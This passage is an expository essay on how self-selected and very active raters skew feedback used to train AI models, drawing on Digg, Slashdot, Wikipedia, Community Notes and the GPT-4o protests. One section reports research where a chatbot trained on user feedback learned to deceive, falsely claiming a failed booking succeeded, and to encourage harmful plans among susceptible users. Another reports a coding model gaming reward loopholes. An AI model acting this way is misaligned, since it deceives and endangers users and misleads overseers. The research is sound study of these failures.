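One finding suggests that people who give hearts are unusual. Han and colleagues found that users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, even after allowing for how many requests they had sent. They offer this as evidence that hearts measure satisfaction. It also means that the hearts came disproportionately from people who would keep using the chatbot, and that people who tried it once and left had less influence on how it changed.

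### Feedback without a button

A developer can avoid the problem of people who never click by learning from what all users do. Companion apps did this early. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) described a reward model for Chai Research's social chatbots. The model learned from labels generated automatically from users' interactions, and the chatbots used it to reject low-scoring replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and user retention rose by more than 30%.

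The users in these tests were new, so the gain doesn't depend on long-standing fans. But they had all chosen a companion app, and people who chat more produce more of the data the chatbot learns from. A chatbot can also make conversations longer either by being better company or by making it harder to leave, and you can't tell which from conversation length or retention.

By 2026 a developer could run this kind of loop several times a day. Cursor makes a tool for writing software with AI, and its *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes how it trains its coding model on its users' behaviour. According to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for programmers, Cursor released a new version every five hours. In a live test, Cursor found that users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

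At that speed, 115 rounds would take 24 days. In the earlier calculation, that many rounds were enough for a 51% preference to take over an image generator. The comparison is rough, because each of Cursor's updates may change the model far less than a full round of retraining on users' picks. But retraining is no longer slow enough to offer much protection against a small bias.

The failures Cursor found came from loopholes in how the company turned behaviour into rewards, and had little to do with users' taste. According to daily.dev, the model learned to produce broken commands, which avoided a bad score, and to ask needless questions, which delayed making an edit. These loopholes would have existed whoever was using the tool. Programmers can also often find out within minutes whether an answer worked, which is an advantage over people seeking advice.

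Learning from more people seems to help. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 examples of feedback from a collection of real chatbot conversations and trained reward models on them without asking anyone to compare answers. These models matched or beat conventional reward models, and including more users made them stronger. This is a good reason not to rely on a few busy contributors, but it doesn't show that the people in the collection want the same things as people outside it.

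### When only a few users are susceptible

All these systems learn mainly from the combined feedback of many people, so a small group should have only a small effect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes an exception. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly tuned a small chatbot on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one set of conversations, these users told the chatbot about a problem such as the temptation to take drugs.

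When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot soon learned to encourage them. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement, and described those users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving the other users sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

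Here the harm does come from who rates, but a better sample wouldn't remove it. Each person's feedback shapes how the model treats similar people, so the model can please the susceptible 2% and everyone else at once, without the 2% having to outvote anyone. Checking the average wouldn't reliably reveal the harm either. A random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including nobody from the 2%, and even a sample that includes two of them would look fine on average. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

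The cause was the opposite in another of the experiments, in which the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave worse feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Any group of raters would have rewarded the lie, because no user could have known at the time that the booking had failed.

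Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip instead. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

All the users in these experiments were simulated. The researchers say that testing on real people would be costly and perhaps unethical, and they concede that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. The simulated users also responded far more consistently than people do, which must have made the 2% easier to find. The experiments show that a model can learn to treat susceptible users differently, but they don't measure how often this happens in products.

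In real training, behaviour rewarded for one group of users can also spread to others. In 2026 OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Gizmodo reports that the mentions were especially common in answers to people who had chosen an optional "Nerdy" personality, and that one reward signal had favoured answers with these creatures in them. The mentions then spread to answers for other users. They even increased in GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, because that model had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

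A faulty reward caused this, and no group of raters had asked for goblins. But anyone who hopes to give each community its own style within a shared model faces a similar risk. A style that a developer rewards for some users may appear in answers to everyone else, especially if later models learn from earlier ones.

### Approval before regret

The closest real evidence on susceptible users comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential. In one common pattern, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. In another, it wrote complete messages for a user to send to a partner.

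Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate collection of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumb up or down, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

Approval was lower when users could see the harm. Some people said they regretted sending a message the chatbot wrote, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Conversations in which people had acted on the chatbot's words or judgements in this way got far fewer thumbs-up than average. But where people had apparently come to believe something false, approval stayed above average. Most of them showed no regret, presumably because they still believed it.

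This is the best evidence so far that timing matters. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks before the message gets a reply or the theory is proved wrong. Asking the same people a month later might fix that, at least for advice they have had time to try, but it wouldn't work for someone who still believes in the conspiracy. Asking a more representative group at the same moment wouldn't fix the timing problem at all.

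Still, the comparison is between different conversations, and probably different people. Users who ask a chatbot to make their romantic decisions may give more positive ratings whatever it answers. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, which makes it less likely that some topics just attract happier raters. But they couldn't see how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. They acknowledge this, and also that people who leave feedback are not typical of Claude's users.

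The mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New models came out at about that time, but the rise took several months. The researchers suggest that users may have grown more willing to confide in the chatbot, and that as models made fewer basic mistakes, people had less to complain about, so emotional conversations made up a larger share of the feedback. If so, a developer's feedback could become more emotional without any change in what most users wanted.

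Finally, the researchers tested whether a reward model would pass on users' preference for disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial requests designed to elicit such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones scored highest by a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting from more answers did not much change how often the chosen ones were disempowering. The reward model therefore favoured disempowering answers less than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it did little to filter them out.

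## How the most active members gain control

A few people can supply most of a model's ratings without deciding the result. This happened with the image generator's 100 enthusiasts, whose votes were split. To gain control, the most active members need something else, such as power over the rules, the departure of people who disagree, or an agreement to vote together.

Companies rarely publish who rated what, so the best records come from websites whose members moderate each other. Small groups that took control usually did so in stages. Their members did much of the work, which gave them influence over the rules and how the site treated newcomers. People who disagreed left, and those who stayed found it easier to win votes.

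### Unequal work on Digg and Slashdot

Digg was a popular news site where members posted links and voted them up or down. Stories with enough support reached the front page. In a sample of 2,679 front-page stories from twelve months around 2010, 25 members had posted 31% and the top 100 had posted 58%. Kristina Lerman, a computer scientist who studied the site, said in *Digg This*, an article from her research institute, ISI, that the top 30 users were responsible for the "vast majority" of front-page stories. She may have been describing an earlier period, but the sample count is more reliable.

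These members still needed other people's votes, but each was linked to hundreds or thousands of users who saw their recommendations and could vote for them. *Analysis of Social Voting Patterns on Digg* (2008) cites earlier work by Lerman showing that well-connected users got more stories promoted, even when the stories weren't very interesting. A story's vote count therefore partly reflected how many people followed whoever posted it. An image generator that learned from likes in a public gallery could have the same problem.

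Removing rewards for activity may not change much. *User Participation in Social Media* (Lerman, 2007) followed Digg's top users for a year and found that their activity fell gradually after a bitter controversy in September 2006. Digg also stopped ranking its users, which seemed to have no effect on the decline.

Slashdot, a technology news site, limited how many ratings each reader could give. It gave selected readers five points at a time to use within three days, and each point moved a comment's score up or down by one. *Slash(dot) and Burn* (Lampe and Resnick, 2004) studied two months of this system in 2003, when 24,069 people rated comments, half of them seven times or fewer. Apart from paid staff, nobody gave more than 164 of the 293,608 ratings, or 0.06%. By comparison, 50 volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings in one of the datasets behind LAION's aesthetics predictor. About a third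 of Slashdot's raters posted no comments during the two months, so the ratings also included the views of quieter members.

Slashdot asked other users to check whether ratings were fair, and they agreed with the rating in 92% of checks, but in only 77% of checks on negative ratings. When at least two-thirds of the checkers judged a rating unfair, another moderator reversed it only 34% of the time for positive ratings and 40% for negative ones.

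This was partly because many readers never saw comments with low scores. Moderators reversed 57% of unfair negative ratings on comments with a score of 4, but only 25% on those at −1. They also rated 59% of the earliest comments in a discussion and 7% of the latest. Even though votes were rationed, people who arrived early had more influence over what everyone else read.

Rationing moderation on Slashdot stopped a few people from dominating, but it didn't make the raters representative. Users had to earn a good reputation before they could moderate, partly by writing comments that other moderators liked. The people who checked moderation for fairness were Slashdot users too, so their agreement shows that moderators followed the site's standards, which an outsider might not share.

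### Who makes the rules

Early in the twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that as a democratic organisation grows, a small group of leaders takes control and begins to pursue its own interests. He called this the "iron law of oligarchy". In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill tested this claim on 683 wikis hosted by Wikia. Many were about games, films or television shows, so their contributors were enthusiasts.

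A wiki's administrators can delete pages and block users. The software sets no limit on the number of administrators, so a growing wiki could easily share this power by appointing more, but most didn't. The typical wiki had 218 contributors and seven administrators, and only 2% of wikis appointed a new administrator in any given week. Shaw and Hill compared wikis of different sizes, adjusting for age and activity, and estimated that doubling the number of contributors lowered the odds of a new appointment by about 14%.

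Administrators of larger wikis also did more of the editing on pages about rules and more often undid the work of experienced contributors, but both effects were tiny. The coefficients imply increases of roughly 2% and 3% when the number of contributors doubles. The paper's text gives much larger figures, but they don't match its coefficients, and Shaw and Hill describe the effects as fractions of an edit per week.

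The study is good evidence that leadership doesn't grow to match membership. Its evidence that leaders' interests diverge from other members' is weak, because an administrator who undoes an experienced member's edit may be imposing a personal view or just correcting a mistake.

On the English Wikipedia, the rules became harder to change. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that the community accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. Over time, editors also became more likely to undo changes to existing rules, especially changes made by newer editors. Newer editors had more success with essays of advice, which nobody has to follow.

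### Newcomers who don't stay

Halfaker and colleagues also asked why Wikipedia's number of active editors fell after peaking at 56,400 in March 2007. With help from Wikipedia volunteers, they judged the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year, without knowing when the edits had been made. The share of newcomers who were trying to help stayed fairly steady from 2006, so a rise in vandals doesn't explain the decline.

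The community changed how it treated well-meaning newcomers. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. Editors increasingly used software that let them reject changes with one click. When newcomers tried to discuss a rejected edit, users of Huggle, the fastest of these tools, replied 7% of the time, while editors who had undone the work by hand replied more than half the time.

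Rejection can't directly explain most of the fall. Even if the extra 12.1% of newcomers whose edits were undone had all left, when 25.6% of them would normally have stayed, survival would have dropped by about 3 percentage points, but it dropped by 14. Editors also deleted whole articles that newcomers had started, and an unfriendly atmosphere may have put off people whose own edits survived. Halfaker and colleagues also found that newcomers became less likely to stay for reasons their measures of rejection didn't capture.

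Researchers later found the same pattern outside Wikipedia. When they repeated some of these tests on hundreds of Wikia's wikis, rejection was again linked to newcomers leaving, and rules again became entrenched.

Newcomers who dislike a model's usual style may leave before rating anything, so the company tuning it can lose them even if no one rejects them.

### Voting as a bloc

Organised voting lets a small group win without waiting for others to leave. In 2010 the news site AlterNet accused a conservative group called the Digg Patriots of working together to bury left-wing stories. According to PR Watch's *"Digg Patriots" Shut Out Liberal Content*, the group could bury more than 90% of liberal users' posts within one to three hours, and some members had several accounts. FutureFive's *Digg investigates censorship claim* (2010) reported that Digg was looking into the accusation. The group's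 leaked emails, nearly 13,000 over eleven months, leave little doubt that its members coordinated, but the 90% figure is harder to check.

Digg announced that its next version would replace the bury button with one for reporting abuse. Slashdot's *Buried By The Brigade At Digg* found it plausible that organised burying does more harm than organised promotion. Slashdot's own ratings suggest this is because few people see a buried item, so few can rescue it. But removing the bury button would not stop other groups that had organised to promote stories.

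A bloc can be very small if everyone else is divided. Suppose that 44% of an image generator's other users prefer ornate images, and each of them rates once. If 12 people in 1,000 rate ten times each and always choose ornate, they give it a narrow majority:

(120 + 0.44 × 988) / (120 + 988) ≈ 50.1%

Thirty such people would raise it to 57%, close to the 61% that the 100 divided enthusiasts produced. The bloc would need far more members against a large majority.

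Volunteers write and rate the notes in Community Notes, the system X uses to add corrections to misleading posts. It should be harder to take over because X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In 2022 Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that participants in the pilot version, Birdwatch, were more likely to criticise posts from political opponents and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. Participants' politics predicted their judgements far better than the content of the posts or notes did.

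Their corrections may still have been right, since people may be good at spotting the other side's errors. But requiring both sides to agree gives each something like a veto, so the rule that stops one group from publishing whatever it likes can also help a group silence others. Bao Tran Truong and colleagues simulated the system in 2025 and found that a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could keep helpful notes of its choosing from appearing. Because the raters were simulated, the study shows a weakness in the design but not how often anyone exploits it.

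### The takeover of the Croatian Wikipedia

All the stages occurred on the Croatian Wikipedia, which a small group of administrators controlled from at least 2011 to 2020. They introduced far-right bias and false history. From 2017 to 2020, for example, its article on Jasenovac described the concentration and extermination camp, which Croatia's fascist regime ran during the Second World War, as a "collection and labor camp". For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed 15 people, including editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions, to find out why only the Croatian one was captured.

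The founders of the Croatian edition became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second group of administrators took over. For a time, one of them was almost the only active member who could appoint others. New leaders rose through personal connections. The group made decisions in private chats, then presented them as settled. It also used fake accounts in elections for administrators and placed allies in the posts responsible for detecting such accounts.

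With few rules to restrain them, administrators blocked their critics. They used a policy against hate speech to block one editor who had pointed out the site's far-right bias. They repeatedly deleted another editor's changes to articles on progressive issues, citing technicalities of language or style. Many editors stopped contributing.

The Serbian edition had a similar audience and was just as attractive to nationalists, but its founders shared power early. One founder recalled making anyone who stayed for a month an administrator, and letting anyone who stayed for two months appoint others. The edition later adopted rules for removing administrators, and limited voting to people who had edited recently and had held an account for at least three months. Its members were also politically mixed, so neither side could easily take over.

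The number of active editors would not have revealed the problem, because a community can look busy after many of the people who disagree have left. Since 2016, the Croatian edition has averaged 181 active editors a month and the Serbian edition 318, or about 37 and 44 per million native speakers. These averages include some time after the group lost power, which may hide part of the damage.

Kharazian and colleagues can't prove which difference between the editions mattered most, because they compared only two editions and relied on people's memories of events up to 17 years earlier. A report commissioned by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, put more weight on the decision to create separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions. Smallbones (2021) explains the reasoning in *Croatian Wikipedia*, an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. Splitting one language community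 let people sort themselves by political view, and each edition lost the variety of editors that normally keeps articles balanced. Kharazian and colleagues reply that the Serbian and Bosnian editions split off too, and nobody captured them. The split may still have made capture possible, even if it didn't make it likely.

Either way, the case is a warning for anyone who wants each community to tune its own model. Separate models reduce conflict between groups, but they also remove the outsiders who might object when a few members take over. The Croatian group lost control about 13 years after editors began complaining, largely because of volunteers, including some from outside the edition. Smallbones reports that some disaffected editors then came back and that volunteers were rewriting articles.

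### The people who keep a community running

Most communities with a core of very active members don't end up like this. Many editions of Wikipedia have private groups of editors, and one experienced volunteer told Kharazian and colleagues that these groups pose little risk where strong rules and institutions already exist. *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* traced how Wikipedia developed its policy on verifying facts and found many factors that prevented or slowed the growth of oligarchy.

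The core also does work that few others want. Attacking a wiki takes much less effort than protecting it, and most volunteers would rather write articles than check other people's. If Wikipedia limited its busiest editors to a casual member's workload, much of the vandalism would stay up. Wikipedia also had good reasons for some of its harshness towards newcomers. False claims about living people had caused a scandal, and co-founder Jimmy Wales had urged editors to put quality before quantity.

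This is a strong argument for letting enthusiasts do the upkeep, but it applies less well to ratings of taste. An enthusiast who removes thousands of spam posts or broken images saves everyone else the trouble. When an enthusiast submits thousands of style ratings, though, other users may want a different style, and they could have given their own ratings.

### When some of the picks are hostile

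People who rate a model usually have less power than a wiki's administrators. They can't block each other or change the rules, and many never meet. But the model is trained on their choices, so a group that deliberately chose badly could affect later versions.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, added such a group to the theory of curation. Let r be the reward that ordinary users get from an output and s the reward that guides the other group's picks. The group makes a share φ (phi) of all picks. When people choose from many options, the formula for the next model implies:

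change in average exp(r) = (1 − φ) × variance of exp(r) / average exp(r) + φ × covariance of exp(r) and exp(s) / average exp(s)

The first part comes from ordinary users and is never negative. The second part depends on whether the two groups tend to like the same outputs. If they do, the covariance is positive and the model keeps improving for ordinary users, no matter how many picks the other group makes. If their tastes are opposed, the second part is negative, and a large enough φ makes the model worse for ordinary users.

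Enthusiasts often agree with other people about what is good, which is fairly reassuring. But the covariance between the two groups' ratings covers only the current model's outputs, so it can change as the model changes. For example, enthusiasts and casual users may both reject badly drawn pictures. Once the model stops producing those, the remaining choices may be mostly between ornate and plain pictures, and the two groups disagree about those.

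Wei and Zhang tested deliberate sabotage on a small image model and found that it did much more harm than the same number of random errors. Simulated users ranked ten classes of picture, with airplanes first and trucks last. In each round the model produced 50,000 pictures and trained on a selected 25,000 of them. When the researchers reversed 20% of the recorded preferences, picking the ones that would do damage, the model came to produce mostly the classes that users liked least. When they reversed 20% at random, it still produced a reasonable share of airplanes and cars, though the results varied a lot from run to run.

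Adding real pictures to the training data pulled the model back towards the original mix of classes, but not towards what users preferred. Wei and Zhang point out that removing unusual ratings could also remove the genuine preferences of a minority.

A hostile group would find it hard to supply 20% of the preferences for a product with millions of active raters, but much easier where a few dozen people give most of the ratings. The experiment also assumed that the saboteurs knew a good deal about other users' tastes and how many of their changes would succeed. Still, the danger extends beyond small image models. Researchers have shown that feedback from a few users can alter a language model's answers for everyone.

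### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best-known case of devoted users changing an AI company's plans came about through public protest. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users relied on the older model for creative work, and others thought of it as a companion. They protested on Reddit and X, many with the hashtag #keep4o. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and the company soon restored it. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so only a tiny fraction of them can have taken part.

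OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all, and did so on 13 February despite new protests. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which for a service of ChatGPT's size means hundreds of thousands of people. The percentage also understates the model's appeal, because only paying users could choose it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be about 2% of those who had the choice. That is a small minority, but other subscribers may have liked GPT-4o without bothering to switch back to it.

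Restoring the model looks more like an answer to a legitimate complaint than like capture. The campaigners were the people most affected, and they mainly wanted to keep their own access to it. Other users could ignore the extra option, although OpenAI had to pay to run it. A survey of all users would have been a poor guide, since most had little reason to care either way. The campaigners also didn't control what happened next, and OpenAI retired the model six months later.

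In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it felt too formal. This changed the default for everyone, including people who had liked the plainer manner and had no reason to campaign for it. OpenAI may have had other evidence that most users wanted the change, but if it relied mainly on the complaints, a vocal minority set the tone for hundreds of millions of people, whether or not anyone intended it. Later versions of ChatGPT let users adjust the warmth themselves, which is a better response to the original complaints.

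The campaigners' attachment to GPT-4o doesn't show that the model was good for them. OpenAI had tried to correct its flattery that spring, and people can sincerely miss a chatbot that gave them bad advice. But to dismiss their complaint because the model was bad for them, OpenAI would have needed evidence of harm, which the group's small size didn't provide.

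## What weighting, voting rules and sampling can repair

Correcting one distortion can leave the others in place. If a developer corrected the image generator's ratings so that ornate images won 44% of mixed pairs, in line with users' preferences, ten rounds of retraining on picks would still shrink ornate images to 23% of the output. Reference data would slow this decline, but it wouldn't correct a bias in who rates. A developer needs to know which distortion is affecting its ratings or training before choosing a repair.

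### Counting frequent raters for less

The usual repair for a composition effect is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each rating in inverse proportion to the chance that a user would give it. The image generator's enthusiasts rate ten times as often as other users, so each of their ratings counts as one tenth:

(800/10 + 360) / (1,000/10 + 900) = 440 / 1,000 = 44%

This matches the true figure.

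But suppose that half of the 900 other users never rate. Only 20% of these 450 silent users like ornate images, compared with 60% of the 450 who do rate, so the true figure is still 44%. The developer knows how many users it has, and counts each ordinary rating twice so that 450 raters stand in for 900 people:

(800/10 + 2 × 270) / (1,000/10 + 2 × 450) = 620 / 1,000 = 62%

Unweighted ratings would have given 74%, so weighting removes 12 points of error and leaves 18. The weighted estimate is still wrong about which style most users prefer, and no one could detect the mistake from the ratings alone.

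A silent user's chance of rating is zero, so the correct weight would be one divided by zero. By doubling the ordinary ratings, the developer has assumed that silent users share the tastes of those who rate. More ratings from the same people can't test that assumption, but a few answers from silent users can. If the developer asked 100 of them at random and 20 preferred ornate images, the estimate would be:

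0.10 × 80% + 0.45 × 60% + 0.45 × 20% = 44%

Even with such a small sample, chance would typically move the result by less than two points. But some silent users would ignore the question, and the developer can't ask people who never signed up.

### Songs and coats

Weighting can also correct for people's choice of what to rate. In the earlier example of a style that 300 people loved and 700 mildly disliked, the developer received 30 thumbs up and 7 thumbs down, because each person in the first group had a 0.1 chance of rating and each person in the second had a 0.01 chance. Dividing each count by that group's chance of rating gives 30/0.1 = 300 and 7/0.01 = 700, so approval falls from 81% to the correct 30%. The correction is fragile, though. If nine people had clicked thumbs-down instead of seven, the corrected figure would have been 25%.

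The developer also has to find out the 0.1 and the 0.01, and the thumbs alone don't contain them. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, worked on this problem for recommender systems. One of their methods uses Bayes' rule:

chance of rating a song you would score r = (share of voluntary ratings that are r × share of songs rated) / share of all songs you would score r

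The two quantities in the numerator come from ordinary ratings. The denominator requires people's ratings of songs they didn't choose to rate, so the researchers used the Yahoo survey, in which listeners rated random songs. They used only 5% of the survey, or about 2,700 ratings, to calculate weights for more than 300,000 voluntary ratings. On the rest of the survey, the weighted model's average squared error was 0.99, compared with 1.89 for the same kind of model without weights.

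For a second test, 290 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked for a coat in a mock online shop. Each then rated 24 coats they had explored and 16 that the researchers picked at random. This time the weights came from details such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour, not from random ratings, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The lack of random ratings may not fully explain the smaller improvement, because coats and songs differ in many other ways. Still, halving the error on the songs took only 2,700 random ratings.

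The weights don't have to be perfect. When Schnabel and colleagues deliberately degraded them in a simulation, weighting still estimated a recommender's accuracy at least as well as ignoring selection did. But the method assumes that every rating had some chance of appearing, and neither experiment included people who never rate. Yahoo's listeners had already volunteered ratings, and the coat shoppers rated what the researchers told them to. The results are therefore good evidence that weighting can correct for which things people rate, but they provide almost no evidence that it can correct for who rates.

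### Guessing at the silent majority

A chatbot company without a random sample could try to replace it with assumptions about how people click. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) explains why it would need them. Suppose that 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. If the chatbot satisfies people 30% of the time, then satisfied users click thumbs-up after 17% of answers and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down after 14%. If it satisfies them 70% of the time, those rates are 7% and 33%. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and more feedback of the same kind would not show which is correct.

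The method sorts conversations by topic and estimates, for each topic, the share of good answers and how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click. It uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, so estimates for topics with little feedback draw on data from the other topics, and all estimates start from stated assumptions. The important assumptions are that satisfied users click about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click.

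To test the method, the researchers took about 10,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored. They counted 62.5% of the answers as good, then hid the scores and simulated users' clicks, making dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond. A plain average of the clicks put the share of good answers at 26%, and weighting by topic raised this to 38%. The full method gave 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%. Its error was between 4 and 13 percentage points across four strengths of bias. In the main test, Bayesian versions without the assumptions about clicking were off by 22 to 33 points.

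These results depend heavily on the simulation, which gave satisfied users click rates between 2% and 12%. Those rates average 7%, the same as the starting assumption. A real company wouldn't have such a close match. Meta's chatbot users, for example, gave a heart to only about one message in a thousand. Morandi and Viswanathan advise companies to reset the assumptions using their own counts of thumbs, but to do so they must guess the chatbot's quality, which is what they want to find out.

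The correction can also make the estimate worse. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points, while the plain average was off by only 2.5. A company that isn't sure its unhappy users respond more often would be wise to check a few hundred unrated conversations before relying on this method. Even a perfect correction would show only how good the chatbot is on average, not which answers the users who didn't respond would have preferred.

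### Limits on each rater

Counting each person once is a simpler remedy for capture by a few very active raters. In the earlier example, a bloc of 30 people who rated ten times each and always chose ornate images raised the result from 44% to 57%. If each person counted once, the bloc would raise it only to 46%.

The developer can keep all of a person's ratings and still give everyone equal total weight by dividing the weight of each rating by the number that person gave. This preserves the extra information from someone who rates ten different pairs rather than one. This weighting is easy for a service with paying subscribers, but a site with anonymous visitors can't do it reliably because one person can appear as several.

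Limits on how often each person can rate also do nothing about a large group of enthusiasts who each rate once. The limits keep frequent raters from gaining extra influence, but enthusiasts are still overrepresented if they are more likely than other users to rate at all.

### Careless or just different?

Some users click without reading, and a developer may want to remove their ratings. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose to find them by showing people answers from two chatbots, one stronger than the other. They describe a user's choices with this formula:

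chance of picking the stronger chatbot = 1/2 + η × (w − 1/2)

Here w is how often the whole population prefers the stronger chatbot, and η (eta) is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If w is 74%, a fully attentive user should pick the stronger chatbot in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user clicking at random should pick it in about 25.

In the main experiments, 400 simulated users made 50 comparisons each. Dropping the least attentive fifth raised the tuned model's win rate against the untuned one by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both answers came from the same chatbot, dropping users made no difference, because careful and careless users then looked alike.

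The method can't distinguish carelessness from disagreement. Someone who thinks hard and prefers the weaker chatbot half the time looks the same as someone who clicks at random. So does someone who prefers it every time, because η can't go below zero. This didn't matter in the experiment, because a single reward model supplied every attentive user's taste, so nobody had a good reason to disagree. With real users, the filter could remove the people whose tastes are already rare in the data.

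Filtering out inattentive raters requires a long record for each user. Cai and Li suggest keeping only users who are attentive with 95% certainty, and someone with one or two ratings could hardly meet that standard. Enthusiasts would pass most easily, so a filter meant to improve the ratings could make the composition effect worse.

Midjourney has a better option because it chooses which images its raters compare. It could occasionally include a pair in which one picture is obviously broken. Anyone who often picks the broken one isn't paying attention, whatever style they like.

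### Asking for agreement across camps

Community Notes on X resists capture through bridging-based ranking, a rule that rewards approval from people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula it uses to predict how rater u will rate note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

μ (mu) is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is higher for lenient raters. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If they are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If they are on opposite sides, it goes down. That leaves i_n, the note's intercept, for approval that neither leniency nor a shared viewpoint explains. Under the published rules, a note appears in public if its intercept is at least 0.40.

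A simplified case shows why the intercept measures approval across camps. Leave out μ and leniency, and suppose that raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Approval is then i_n + f_n in one camp and i_n − f_n in the other, so the intercept is the average of the two camps' approval, whatever their size. Now suppose 90 raters come from one camp and 10 from the other. A note that pleases all of the 90 and none of the 10 has 90% approval but an intercept of only 0.5. A note that pleases 70% of each camp has an intercept of 0.7 and ranks higher. (The real intercepts run lower, because the other terms explain part of the approval.)

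The real algorithm infers the viewpoints from the ratings, without asking anyone about politics. When fitting the formula, it penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large viewpoints, so it attributes approval to a shared viewpoint wherever it can. In the United States, the resulting scale closely follows party lines. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the scale, and about 95% of notes on Democratic members' posts fell on the other.

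Wojcik and colleagues, who worked for Twitter, tested the results by surveying random samples of users who had not volunteered for the Birdwatch programme. In a survey of 7,387 people, those who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than those who saw no note. For notes with at least 84% approval in a simple vote, the reduction was 22%. Republicans in particular found the bridging notes more helpful, by about 10 percentage points. In a live experiment, users who saw the selected notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the tweet.

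This is unusually good evidence for a repair, since self-selected raters chose the notes and a sample of other users judged them. But the repair's success may depend on the subject. People who disagree about politics can still agree that a photograph is from the wrong year, but two camps that like different styles may have nothing to agree on. If one camp approves only of ornate images and the other only of plain ones, both styles get an intercept of 0.5, even if one camp is ten times larger. A developer who used the intercept as a reward would favour pictures that neither camp minds, perhaps at the expense of pictures that one camp loves.

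### What bridging leaves out

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined 1.9 million notes written by March 2025. Only 12% of the notes flagging a post as misleading appeared in public. The algorithm rejected about 3% as unhelpful, and the other 85% never got enough ratings from varied raters for a decision either way.

Notes on divisive subjects appeared less often. Around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of notes about the election appeared, compared with 14.7% of all notes at the time. Notes about elections in Britain, France and Germany also appeared less often than notes overall, though the gaps were smaller. Notes about scams and impersonation, which hardly anyone defends, appeared 39% of the time.

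These figures don't prove that the algorithm hid good notes, because people may write worse ones during elections. But *The trust consensus paradox*, a report by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. This suggests that worse notes aren't the whole explanation. When a helpful note did appear, it typically came more than 15 hours after the post, when most people had already seen it.

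Meta uses a similar rule on its platforms. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* reported in September 2025 that Meta had published 6% of more than 15,000 notes.

A chatbot can't leave 85% of its questions undecided, so a developer who tuned it this way would need another rule for questions on which the camps disagree. The model might set out both sides' views on a political question, but for the style of a picture, the developer would probably be better off asking the user.

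### Busy raters can still block a note

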